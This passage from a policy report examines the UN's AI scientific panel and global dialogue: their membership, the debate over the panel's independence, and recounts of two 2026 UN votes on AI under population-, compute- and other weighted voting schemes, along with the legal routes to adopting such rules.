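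The assembly would have almost no power of its own. It could not inspect a data centre or make a government inspect one. It would be most likely to change what developers do through members who return to their national parliaments and vote for the necessary laws, which is a good reason not to hurry towards direct elections.

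## Seats without votes: the UN scientific panel and the global dialogue

A UN parliamentary assembly is still a proposal, but the UN already has two advisory bodies on AI in which governments cast no votes. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325) created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a global dialogue to discuss how to govern it. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither can require anything of a state or a company. Because governments don't vote in either body, influence depends on who gets a seat, who speaks and who writes up the result.

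### How the UN chose 40 experts

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not on behalf of a government or employer. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, when they apply and throughout their term.

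The open call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men, whose terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They have 37 nationalities between them, and only China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two members.

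The table compares the panel with the UN's five regional groups. The Western group also includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The population shares are estimates calculated for this report from the 2026 figures used in earlier sections.

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states | Share of their population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
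| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% | about 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | about 57% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | about 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | about 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% | about 4% |

The Western group has about three times as many seats as its share of the world's population would give it. This probably reflects where most AI research takes place, since the resolution makes expertise the main criterion. India has one member, as does Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. The members from Iran, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, have built their careers largely at American universities.

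### Experts who represent no one

Panel members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and the UN states that the panel represents no country or group of countries. The panel therefore fails the authorisation test. Governments appointed the members, but the resolution contains no procedure for removing them, and the public had no part in choosing them.

A varied membership can still make the evidence more representative. The United Nations panel's report describes machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one, a patient's "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". Experts who know a region are more likely to look for such errors and recognise how serious they are, although anyone could have found the underlying study. A varied panel is therefore better at establishing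 whether translation tools are safe in a clinic, but this does not give it a right to decide how much governments should spend on fixing them.

Governments disagreed about whether the experts should answer to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating the panel's members and a channel through which governments could guide its administration. Rich countries firmly opposed the channel. Each side's position suited its interests, since rich countries have far more prominent AI researchers and could expect to do well if members were selected for expertise. But the rich countries also had a good argument, because governments could have used the channel to put pressure on the panel.

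### A first report without recommendations

At its first meeting, in March 2026, the panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel then wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each assessment, which would be far too slow for AI but gives outside experts much more time to find mistakes.

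According to the report, policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence about how well they work. It also listed questions it could not answer, such as whether AI's effects on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

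Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice anyway, since the resolution requires the report to be "non-prescriptive".

The panel did not keep to this strictly. In its report, it calls for more sustained talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. That is close to a policy recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel. A reader who distrusts the UN's role in AI could reasonably ask how the panel reached this view.

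### The dispute over independence

Two days after the panel presented its report in Geneva, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that outsiders had no means of checking whether anyone had captured the panel, but did not claim that anyone had. The panel's report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. The panel also had not published its members' declarations of interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

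The report also does not explain how the panel settles disagreements. It presents a "broad consensus" without requiring members to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings were contested or by how many members. According to the United Nations account, the British delegate had urged the panel's members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion at the Assembly meeting that appointed them.

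Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but then relies on them itself. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. This example is weak because the estimate appears to come from METR, a non-profit evaluator, although METR depends on developers for some of its access to models. The criticism is stronger for benchmark scores that companies publish about their own models.

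They also suspected that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of its best-known members. Some of the civil society groups that met in Geneva that same day complained instead that the report led with AI's opportunities, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. Both sets of critics wanted more about the harm that existing systems do to particular groups. The panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so it cannot easily show that either set of critics is wrong.

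The panel does not appear to have replied directly, but the UN's publications address part of the criticism. According to the FAQ, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. These arrangements are reassuring about government pressure, but they do not resolve the questions about money, members' interests and disagreements.

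A structural problem also remains, because the three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates now staff the panel's secretariat and help run the dialogue where the panel presents its findings. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular output, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The committee seems the most urgent, because it would cost little and panel members already have to disclose their interests to the UN.

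Independence from governments also has a drawback. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this the IPCC's most serious independence problem, but it also means that a government cannot easily disown the summary later. No government has approved the AI panel's findings, so any of them can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

### Two days in Geneva

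The global dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York and open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write a summary of the discussion. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the dialogue says it is not a negotiating forum, and presents this as a way to let every country take part on an equal footing.

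The UN invited all 193 member states to the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, so at least 30 members sent none. The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. One co-chair put the number at 2,200 the next day, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200. The estimates may differ because two other large AI and technology meetings took place in Geneva that week.

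The dialogue did well on inclusion despite the absences. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisers examined in 2024, so more than half of the delegations in Geneva must have come from countries that had joined none.

Many of the 163 delegations probably had little chance to speak. The programme published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours on the first day for governments to address the plenary, which would have been 44 seconds per delegation if divided equally. Governments could also speak in four thematic sessions, but they had to sign up in advance, and two sessions sometimes ran at once, so a lone delegate could not follow everything. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, acknowledged criticism that the dialogue had not accommodated all member states.

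Groups outside government had similar problems. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas, to confirm speakers properly and to give people who could not take the floor another way to contribute. The other co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, agreed that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

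The resolution provided no dedicated budget for travel. Voluntary contributors paid for some participants from developing countries, and the UN names four: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry, and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. UN bodies chose who received the support, which limits the donors' influence over who attended. The UN does not say how much each gave. A poor country cannot plan its participation around donations that may not arrive, and Zambia made much the same point when it abstained on the Russian draft in November.

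The United States took part at working level, five months after its delegate called the dialogue an overreach. Taking part did not commit the American government to anything. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

China's role is harder to judge because Tanner and colleagues describe the American and European statements in Geneva but not a Chinese one. In February, China had asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. At the ITU's summit in Geneva, held the same week as the dialogue, a Chinese government institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. Ten days after the dialogue ended, China opened the Shanghai conference that launched its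 World AI Cooperation Organization. China seems to want influence in the UN's process without depending on it.

### What 1,532 submissions can show

Before the meeting, the UN asked governments, organisations and individuals for their views and received 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

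The submissions are weak evidence that governments do not share their people's priorities, because the other groups consisted of people and organisations that had heard about the consultation and cared enough to write, not a sample of the public. Many probably work on AI professionally.

Geography could also explain the difference. Most of the world's governments are in developing countries, where the lack of computing power and trained staff is an immediate problem. Research institutes and campaign groups are more common in rich countries. If the submissions followed this pattern, the split would be mainly between poorer and richer countries. The UN has put the submissions online, so researchers could check by comparing each government's priorities with those of organisations from the same country.

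Governments may also have favored capacity-building partly out of self-interest, because it brings them money and training, whereas safety rules create work for them and may discourage investors. But a country without trained evaluators cannot check whether a model is safe, so a government that ranked capacity first may have had safety partly in mind.

Whatever the reason for the split, if only governments vote, they will probably give capacity-building more attention than the other groups in the consultation would. That is a reason to let those groups question governments in public, but not to give them votes, since nobody elected them either.

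A self-selected sample cannot show what share of humanity holds a view. An organised campaign can produce hundreds of similar submissions, and the 2.2 billion people who are offline had little chance to contribute. Collecting more submissions in the same way would not remove these biases. A survey that asked random samples of people in many countries to choose between spending on safety and on capacity would be much better evidence of what the public wants. The consultation is more useful for finding arguments and problems the organisers overlooked.

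### A summary in place of a vote

The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
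- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need consideration at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would dispute any of this. Two of the four areas include capacity-building. None is about testing or controlling advanced systems, although safety had its own thematic session. The list therefore looks more like the governments' ranking than the other groups'. The co-chairs were not necessarily biased, because governments may agree about capacity and disagree about safety, and a list of agreements would then look much like this one.

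The civil society coalitions had asked the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach to AI and to name uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance. Neither request appears among the four areas. Since the UN describes the areas as the co-chairs' own observations, the coalitions cannot find out which delegations, if any, opposed the requests.

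The summary is weaker evidence of agreement than an Assembly resolution adopted by consensus, because delegations in Geneva had no text to approve or reject. Two diplomats decided which points counted as convergence, and even if they did so carefully and fairly, a different pair could have written a different list from the same speeches.

### New York in 2027 and signs of influence

The next dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The panel's next annual report will inform the discussion, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Governments will therefore have to negotiate over wording,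 even though the dialogue is not a negotiating forum.

The result will inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, during the session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting, while the UN calls it a recurring annual event. The resolution partly supports both readings, because it provides for annual meetings but specifies only those of 2026 and 2027. If the review reaches no decision, governments could dispute whether a 2028 session has a mandate.

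Before the first session, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) called for an "action-orientated" process in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives alongside the dialogue. To judge whether the dialogue caused any of them, someone would have to separate the new ones from those already under way and check in a year or two which had been carried out.

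The common understandings will be a more direct test. If they repeat the four areas of convergence, the dialogue will have had little effect on what governments are willing to agree to. If they commit governments to something specific that some of them had resisted, such as reporting serious AI incidents in a common format, the dialogue will probably have made a difference. Higher-level American participation would also be a good sign, though it might result more from a policy change in Washington than from anything the UN did.

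The panel's influence is harder to trace. Governments may cite its reports to justify decisions they have already made. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the panel cites and which covers many of the same risks, so if a law were based on a finding in both reports, it would be unclear which one had influenced it. The panel plans shorter briefs on narrower subjects, including child safety and whether existing rules on AI work. Evidence of influence would be much stronger if a government changed a draft law soon after one of these briefs appeared and cited it as the reason.

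## Counting two real AI votes under each scheme

This section recounts two recorded UN votes from 2026 to see whether a different scheme would have changed real decisions about AI. On 12 February the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. In November the Second Committee approved Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 to 57. Each state had one vote in both cases. The recounts are new calculations that keep each government's position and change only the weight of its vote.

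### Which states' positions are known

An exact recount requires the roll calls. February's should appear in the official record of the meeting, which the United Nations' *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026) lists as A/80/PV.72. The Second Committee publishes its roll calls together after a session, so November's may not appear for some weeks. Because press reports name only some of the states, most of the results are ranges.

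According to the United Nations, two states, Paraguay and the United States, voted against the February appointments, and two, Tunisia and Ukraine, abstained. Newsday identified China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia among the 117 supporters. India's position is unknown.

For the November vote, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва (2026), citing the state news agency TASS, listed Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. Russia, its four co-sponsors and Mexico bring the number of known supporters to 12. EconoTimes named nine opponents outside the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. If all 27 EU members voted as Ireland's statement on their behalf implies, 36 of the 57 opponents are known. Zambia abstained. The remaining 67 supporters and 21 opponents are unidentified among the other 144 states.

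### From known positions to ranges

The calculation by population uses the 2026 figures from earlier sections. In November, the 12 known supporters had 3,663 million people and the 36 known opponents had 1,084 million. The yes side's share is lowest if the 67 unknown supporters were the smallest remaining states, with 117 million people in total, and the 21 unknown opponents were the largest, with 2,208 million. The yes side would then have 3,780 million people against 3,292 million, or 53% of the combined population of the two sides. In the opposite case it would have 6,947 million against 1,086 million, or 86%.

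For February, the lowest possible yes share comes from adding the 115 smallest available states to China and Russia. These 117 states have 2,048 million people, and the United States and Paraguay have 356 million, so the yes side had at least 85% of the combined population. The square-root counts use the same steps with the square root of each state's population.

Compute shares are roughly 75% for the United States, 15% for China, 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else. The averaged formula takes the mean of each side's shares of population, compute and states. In the February vote, this gave the yes side a weight of at least (24.8 + 15 + 60.6) / 3, or 33.5%. The no side had 26.8%, nearly all of it from the United States.

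The table gives the yes side's share. The "votes cast" columns follow the UN's present-and-voting rule, while the "all members" columns treat abstentions and absences as votes against.

| | February, votes cast | February, all members | November, votes cast | November, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 98% | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Population | 85–96% | 25–94% | 53–86% | 46–84% |
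| Square root of population | 92–97% | 30–87% | 39–78% | 27–69% |
| Compute share | 17–25% | 15–25% | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| Averaged formula with compute | 56–69% | 33–60% | 40–54% | 34–48% |
| Double majority of states and people | passes | uncertain | passes | fails |

### Results under the UN's present rule

If only votes cast count, the February appointments pass by simple majority under every scheme except compute share. With votes weighted by compute, the United States alone would have outvoted the other 117 governments.

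The Russian draft wins a simple majority by population even in the least favourable case, where Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and 18 other large states all opposed it. It therefore also wins a double majority of the states and people voting. But 79% of the people in the 12 states known to have supported it live in India and China. If India had abstained, the draft's share by population could be as low as 41%, and the only report of India's vote used here comes from the news agency of Russia, which sponsored the draft.

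With square-root weights, the 12 known supporters in the November vote have 18.3% of the total weight and the 36 known opponents have 18.2%, so the states whose votes are unknown would decide the result.

Under the averaged formula, the draft could win only if its supporters had at least 62% of the members' population. The 12 known supporters have 44%. The draft could not reach two-thirds under this formula, whatever the roll call shows. It also fell short of two-thirds under equal votes, but it may have reached two-thirds by population.

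The Binding Triad would reject both proposals, because neither had the support of 129 states. The three-part rule suggested for changing a limit on training would also reject them, because it gives a veto to any state with at least 10% of the world's AI computing power, and the United States, which has at least that much, voted no both times.

Capping the American share at 40% would reverse the February result. If the other members shared the excess in proportion to their computing power, China would have 36% and the EU about 12%. Together they would outvote the United States, and the appointments would pass with 55–60% of the votes cast if all EU members voted yes. In November the EU sided with the United States, so the draft would get at most about 48% and fail. Under a cap, the leading AI state would therefore need allies, and the United States had almost none in February.

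The votes cannot be recounted this way for a UN parliamentary assembly, because a government's vote does not show how its country's members would have split. The main reason for having such an assembly is that members from the same country might vote differently.

### Using a roll call from 2025

An earlier vote can fill in some of the missing positions. In November 2025, 54 states backed an EU amendment to a Second Committee text on trade, according to the United Nations. They included all 36 known opponents of the Russian draft except Paraguay. None of the draft's 12 known supporters backed the amendment, and 10 voted against it. It is therefore reasonable, though far from certain, to assume that those 54 states and Paraguay were 55 of the 57 opponents in November 2026.

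On that assumption, the draft wins 66–82% by population. It would fall short of two-thirds only if the two remaining opponents were Indonesia and either Pakistan or Nigeria, which is unlikely. By square root of population, it wins 51–73%, enough for a simple majority but not necessarily for the 55.5% quota. The averaged formula gives 43–53%, so the result is still too close to call.

The substitution probably overstates the population on the losing side. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania together have more than half the people in the 19 states it adds, and both backed the developing countries' texts on trade and debt that month. Rwanda is also among the 54, but it later told the UN that it had not intended to take part in the vote.

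### Abstentions and absences

The rule on abstentions and absences matters as much as the choice of weights. If both count as votes against, the February appointments still have a majority of states, but the Russian draft does not, so it also fails a double majority under that rule.

The February result is very uncertain when counted by population, because nobody has published which large states were missing. If every state that spoke in favour of the panel, or joined a statement welcoming it, also voted for it, the minimum support rises from 25% to about 32% of the members' population. India's support would raise it to about half. But statements are an imperfect guide to votes, since Ukraine abstained and then joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel.

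The result of the November vote is easier to determine by population. The 12 countries known to have supported it have about 460 million fewer people than half the members' total population. Adding any two of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would make up the difference.

Treating absence as opposition is hard to justify in the February vote. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay welcomed the 40 recommended names on behalf of a group with about 134 members. If the states outside the group that spoke for the panel also voted for it, at most 74 of the group's members did too, and nearly 60 cast no vote on names their own group had welcomed.

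Some delegations miss votes by mistake. The 2025 roll calls record that Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia had intended to support a text on information technology but did not vote. They also list Grenada as voting against a text on debt that it had meant to support. Other states may be absent because their delegations are small or because they have lost their vote over unpaid contributions.

An abstention is more deliberate, and in November there were at least 42. If 22 of those states had voted no, the vote would have tied at 79. Counting abstentions as votes against would remove the option Zambia used to complain about funding without opposing the text, and some abstainers would presumably vote yes instead.

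### Other measures of compute

If votes were weighted by compute, any share above half would let the United States defeat both proposals alone. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 72%, the 71% owned by five American companies and Bessent's 60% are all above half. Weighting votes by notable AI models would give the same result, because the American share was 55% in 2025.

Only Wu Hequan's estimate, which covers all computing capacity, not just AI chips, puts the United States below half. It gives the United States 46% and China 21%, leaving 33% for everyone else. The February appointments would then pass if supporters other than China had more than 25 of those 33 points. This is possible, since America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, but some of the 33 points belong to Taiwan, which has no vote, or to states that were absent.

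The Russian draft would still almost certainly fail. Supporters would have to overcome the American lead over China, so the draft could pass only if the other opponents, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the whole EU, had no more than 4 of the remaining 33 points between them.

February's simple majority under the averaged formula holds under all these changes, because every alternative measure reduces the American share. With Wu's figures, the yes side gets at least 67% of the votes cast, up from 56%. November's result under the same formula remains inconclusive with his figures.

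### Why governments might have voted differently

These recounts assume that governments would have taken the same positions under different rules, which is doubtful. Both votes concerned UN processes, and neither would have limited anyone's AI development. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the panel only assesses existing research, so a government that disliked the appointments lost very little when they passed. A vote on a binding limit would give absent governments a much stronger reason to attend and abstainers a reason to vote for or against.

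The weights would also change a resolution's text before any vote. The Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, took as a sign of broad support. The United States could have asked for a vote, but with one vote among 193 it would probably have lost. With 75% of the votes it could have stopped the resolution by itself, so the negotiators would have had to satisfy it first. They might have created a weaker panel, or none, leaving no list of experts to vote on in February.

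If votes had been weighted by population, sponsors would have concentrated on India, Indonesia and a few other large states. Russia might have dropped passages those states disliked and kept ones that mattered only to small states. The draft that reached the committee might then have won by a larger margin than in the recount.

Heavily weighted votes also make decisions depend on changes within a single government. If votes had been weighted by compute, the 2024 resolution on military AI would have passed and the similar one in 2025 would have failed, because the United States, as the Arms Control Association reported, switched sides. Most other governments kept their positions, and with equal votes both resolutions passed easily.

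China's position could change too if the subject were a limit on training large models, since that would restrict Chinese companies as well as American ones. If China had opposed the November draft and every other known position had stayed the same, the yes side's share by population would have been between 33% and 69%, so a majority would no longer have been guaranteed.

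## Getting a scheme adopted and its decisions obeyed

The recounts applied a new voting rule as if governments had already accepted it. In practice, governments would have to adopt it under their current rules, and then carry out decisions they had voted against.

### Legal routes

The table lists the routes from easiest to hardest. The thresholds for changing the UN Charter come from the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*.

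| Route | What it takes | Who can stop it | Schemes it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body under Article 22 | A majority of the states voting, and two-thirds of them for its budget | Half of the states voting | Advisory bodies, including a parliamentary or citizens' assembly |
| New treaty | Whatever the negotiators agree | Nobody, but any state can stay out | Any scheme |
| Charter amendment under Article 108 | 129 votes in the Assembly and 129 ratifications, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | 65 states or one permanent member | Population weighting or several majorities in the Assembly, or a UN parliament with real powers |
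| Review conference under Article 109 | 129 votes in the Assembly and 9 in the Security Council to call it, then two-thirds of the conference and the same ratifications | 65 states or one permanent member | The same, possibly as a package |

A subsidiary body is the quickest option. The Assembly created the scientific panel by resolution in August 2025 and filled its seats less than six months later. But the Assembly cannot give such a body powers that the Assembly itself lacks, so the body could only advise governments.

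The Assembly also cannot weight its votes by resolution, because Article 18 of the Charter gives each member one vote. In a 1955 opinion on South West Africa, the International Court of Justice held that the Assembly could not use a voting system alien to the Charter. The Assembly could still ask UN staff to publish the population on each side of every recorded vote. The request would need only a simple majority, and the figures would show when the states that won a vote represented fewer people than the states that lost.

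A treaty can contain any voting rule its members accept. The founders of the IMF and Intelsat introduced weighted votes this way. A treaty is also the only realistic route for capability weighting, since the 129 states needed to amend the UN Charter are unlikely to agree to give the United States most of the votes. A majority can start treaty talks even if powerful states object. In November 2024, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a text on tax cooperation by 125 votes to 9, according to the news service RegFollower, with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents. The United States walked out of the negotiations the following February, and the other states could not make it return.

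Governments have made only modest amendments to the UN Charter. Those described in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* enlarged two councils and adjusted some majorities to match. None removed the veto or changed the equal votes of states in the General Assembly.

The enlargement of the Security Council from 11 members to 15 is still mildly encouraging. When the Assembly voted on it in December 1963, China, then represented by Taipei, was the only permanent member in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet the change took effect in August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, so all five must have ratified it within 21 months. Permanent members therefore sometimes ratify a reform they once opposed, at least when it leaves their veto intact.

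A further enlargement has been much harder. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan all want permanent seats. In the session that ended in September 2026, they counted 119 states in favour of adding both permanent and elected members, according to a United Nations transcript. That is a majority, but 10 short of the 129 needed.

No permanent member can veto the calling of a review conference, an advantage that Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* emphasises, but any of them could block the results by refusing to ratify them. The Assembly agreed in principle in 1955 to hold a conference but never set a date. Truthdig reports that Romania, India and Andorra raised the subject in 2026. Bellion-Jourdan (2026) argues in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that better-designed negotiations could overcome the old deadlock. Democracy Without Borders hopes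 a review would make a parliamentary assembly one of the UN's principal organs.

The timetable in Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* has the Charter review conference starting in 2030. Even if governments ratified amendments as fast as they did in the 1960s, none would take effect until about 2032, which is probably too late for the first rules on advanced AI.

### The bootstrapping problem

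States must adopt a new voting rule under the old one, so those that would lose power can vote against it. Under strict population weighting, a state would gain voting share only if it had more than 1/193 of the members' combined population, or about 43 million people, and fewer than 40 states do. Even if all of them supported the change, at least 90 others would have to vote to reduce their own influence. All five permanent members would gain, so small states may be a bigger obstacle to this scheme than the veto.

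Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, mention Barberà and Jackson's work on "self-stable" voting rules. A rule is self-stable if no alternative would defeat it in a vote held under that rule. One vote per state looks self-stable against population weighting, regardless of which rule is better.

Posner and Sykes argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that the main problem with existing rules is intellectual rather than political, because it is hard to design a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. Even if they are right, a better design would still need the votes of states that would lose power under it.

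States can get around the problem by leaving the old organisation and starting a new one, as the major economies did when they set up the WTO. Some other members complained of coercion, according to a passage from Posner and Sykes in *lit review of some international organisations*, a forum version of Forethought's review. The United States could try something similar by selling advanced chips without restrictions only to states that joined a body with weighted votes.

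States may also accept a rule more easily before they know whom it will favour. They know where AI computing power is today but not where it will be in ten years, so a rule that took effect after a delay might win more support. Small states would also give up less if a population count were added to the existing vote instead of replacing it, because they could still block decisions.

### What states would gain or lose

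In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Governments want a say on AI, but they disagree about who should decide.

The United States objects to the UN's new AI bodies but cooperates on AI in groups it leads. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 it signed a joint statement with 34 other nations on a pro-growth approach to AI. To win its support, a world body would have to offer something these groups cannot, most obviously a verified limit on China's AI development. Extra votes will matter little to an American government until it wants such a limit enough to accept one on its own development.

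China voted for the Russian draft in November and proposed equal votes for its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Equal votes pose little risk to China while decisions are advisory, and they appeal to the developing countries whose support it seeks. If a majority could bind Chinese companies, the risk would be much greater, and China would probably want a veto like the one it has in the Security Council.

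Most small states would lose voting share under any weighting. Many belong to the Group of 77. In February, Uruguay called on the group's behalf for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", according to the United Nations. In November, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI as well as in creating and using it, EconoTimes reports. Small states might give up some voting share in return for guaranteed access to chips or money to attend negotiations. A promise of future help would probably not be enough, because they would have fewer votes to enforce it with.

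India would gain the most from population weighting, which would multiply its voting share by about 35. But it has focused on winning a permanent Security Council seat, and campaigning for weighted votes could lose it the support of small states. Pakistan and Mexico would also gain from population weighting, but they oppose new permanent seats, so large developing states have no common scheme to put forward.

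On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which works by consensus, to seek international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

### Which decisions states would accept by majority

Posner and Sykes describe a trade-off between the difficulty of reaching decisions and the losses that a majority can impose, which helps to predict where states would accept majority votes. Decisions are harder to reach under unanimity, partly because the winners may have to arrange compensation for the losers, and partly because a state that would gain anyway can hold out for a payment. Majority rule avoids both problems, but states that expect to be in the minority may refuse to join.

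A formula in Maggi and Morelli's model shows how large the majority should be. Suppose that a decision works only if everyone complies, and that it gives each supporter a net gain G and each opponent a net loss L. The total gain exceeds the total loss when the share of states in favour is above

L / (L + G)

A simple majority is the right threshold when each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains. Two-thirds is right when each opponent loses twice as much, and 85% when each loses nearly six times as much.

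This assumes that outvoted states obey, although nobody can force them to. Maggi and Morelli reason that an outvoted state complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than defecting now. Let V be its average gain from each later decision, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives each decision relative to the one before. If defection would end cooperation for good, the state complies when

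L ≤ δV / (1 − δ)

With V = 1, δ must be at least two-thirds if L = 2 and at least 0.95 if L = 20. So majority voting is easier to sustain in bodies that make frequent decisions and whose members have similar interests. When δ is neither very high nor very low, the best rule in the model is unanimity for high stakes and a majority for low ones. The model assumes that all states are alike before each issue arises, which is far from true of the United States and Tuvalu, so the numbers are only illustrative.

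By this reasoning, states would probably accept majority votes on appointing experts, on a common format for reporting AI incidents and on routine updates to safety tests. They would insist on their own consent before accepting a cap on training or letting inspectors into data centres. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would care little about future cooperation just when it had the most to lose from a limit.

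States would probably also want a strict voting rule for decisions about dividing the benefits of AI. Posner and Sykes argue, in the case of the Seabed Authority, that when a decision mostly moves money from some members to others, deadlock wastes little and the danger of expropriation is greatest.

They also predict that groups of rich states will accept looser voting rules than mixed or poor groups, as Forethought notes. A club of rich democracies might therefore agree to majority votes on binding AI rules before the UN did, though the club would leave out most of humanity.

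The American vote against the panel's 40 experts does not fit these predictions well, because the stakes were low. The United States may have feared that advice would later become rules, since its delegate warned the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. If so, a body could make majority votes on advice more acceptable by requiring a new treaty before any of that advice became binding.

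### Opting out, leaving and staying away

Treaty drafters can make majority votes less threatening by letting outvoted states refuse the result. In the WTO, for example, an amendment that changes members' obligations binds only those that accept it. Drafters can also let states leave the treaty. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where decisions were made by majority or weighted vote than where they required unanimity. They interpret a right to leave as insurance for weak states. But in a treaty limiting AI training, that right would give strong states more power, because if the United States left, the treaty would no longer cover most of what it had regulated.

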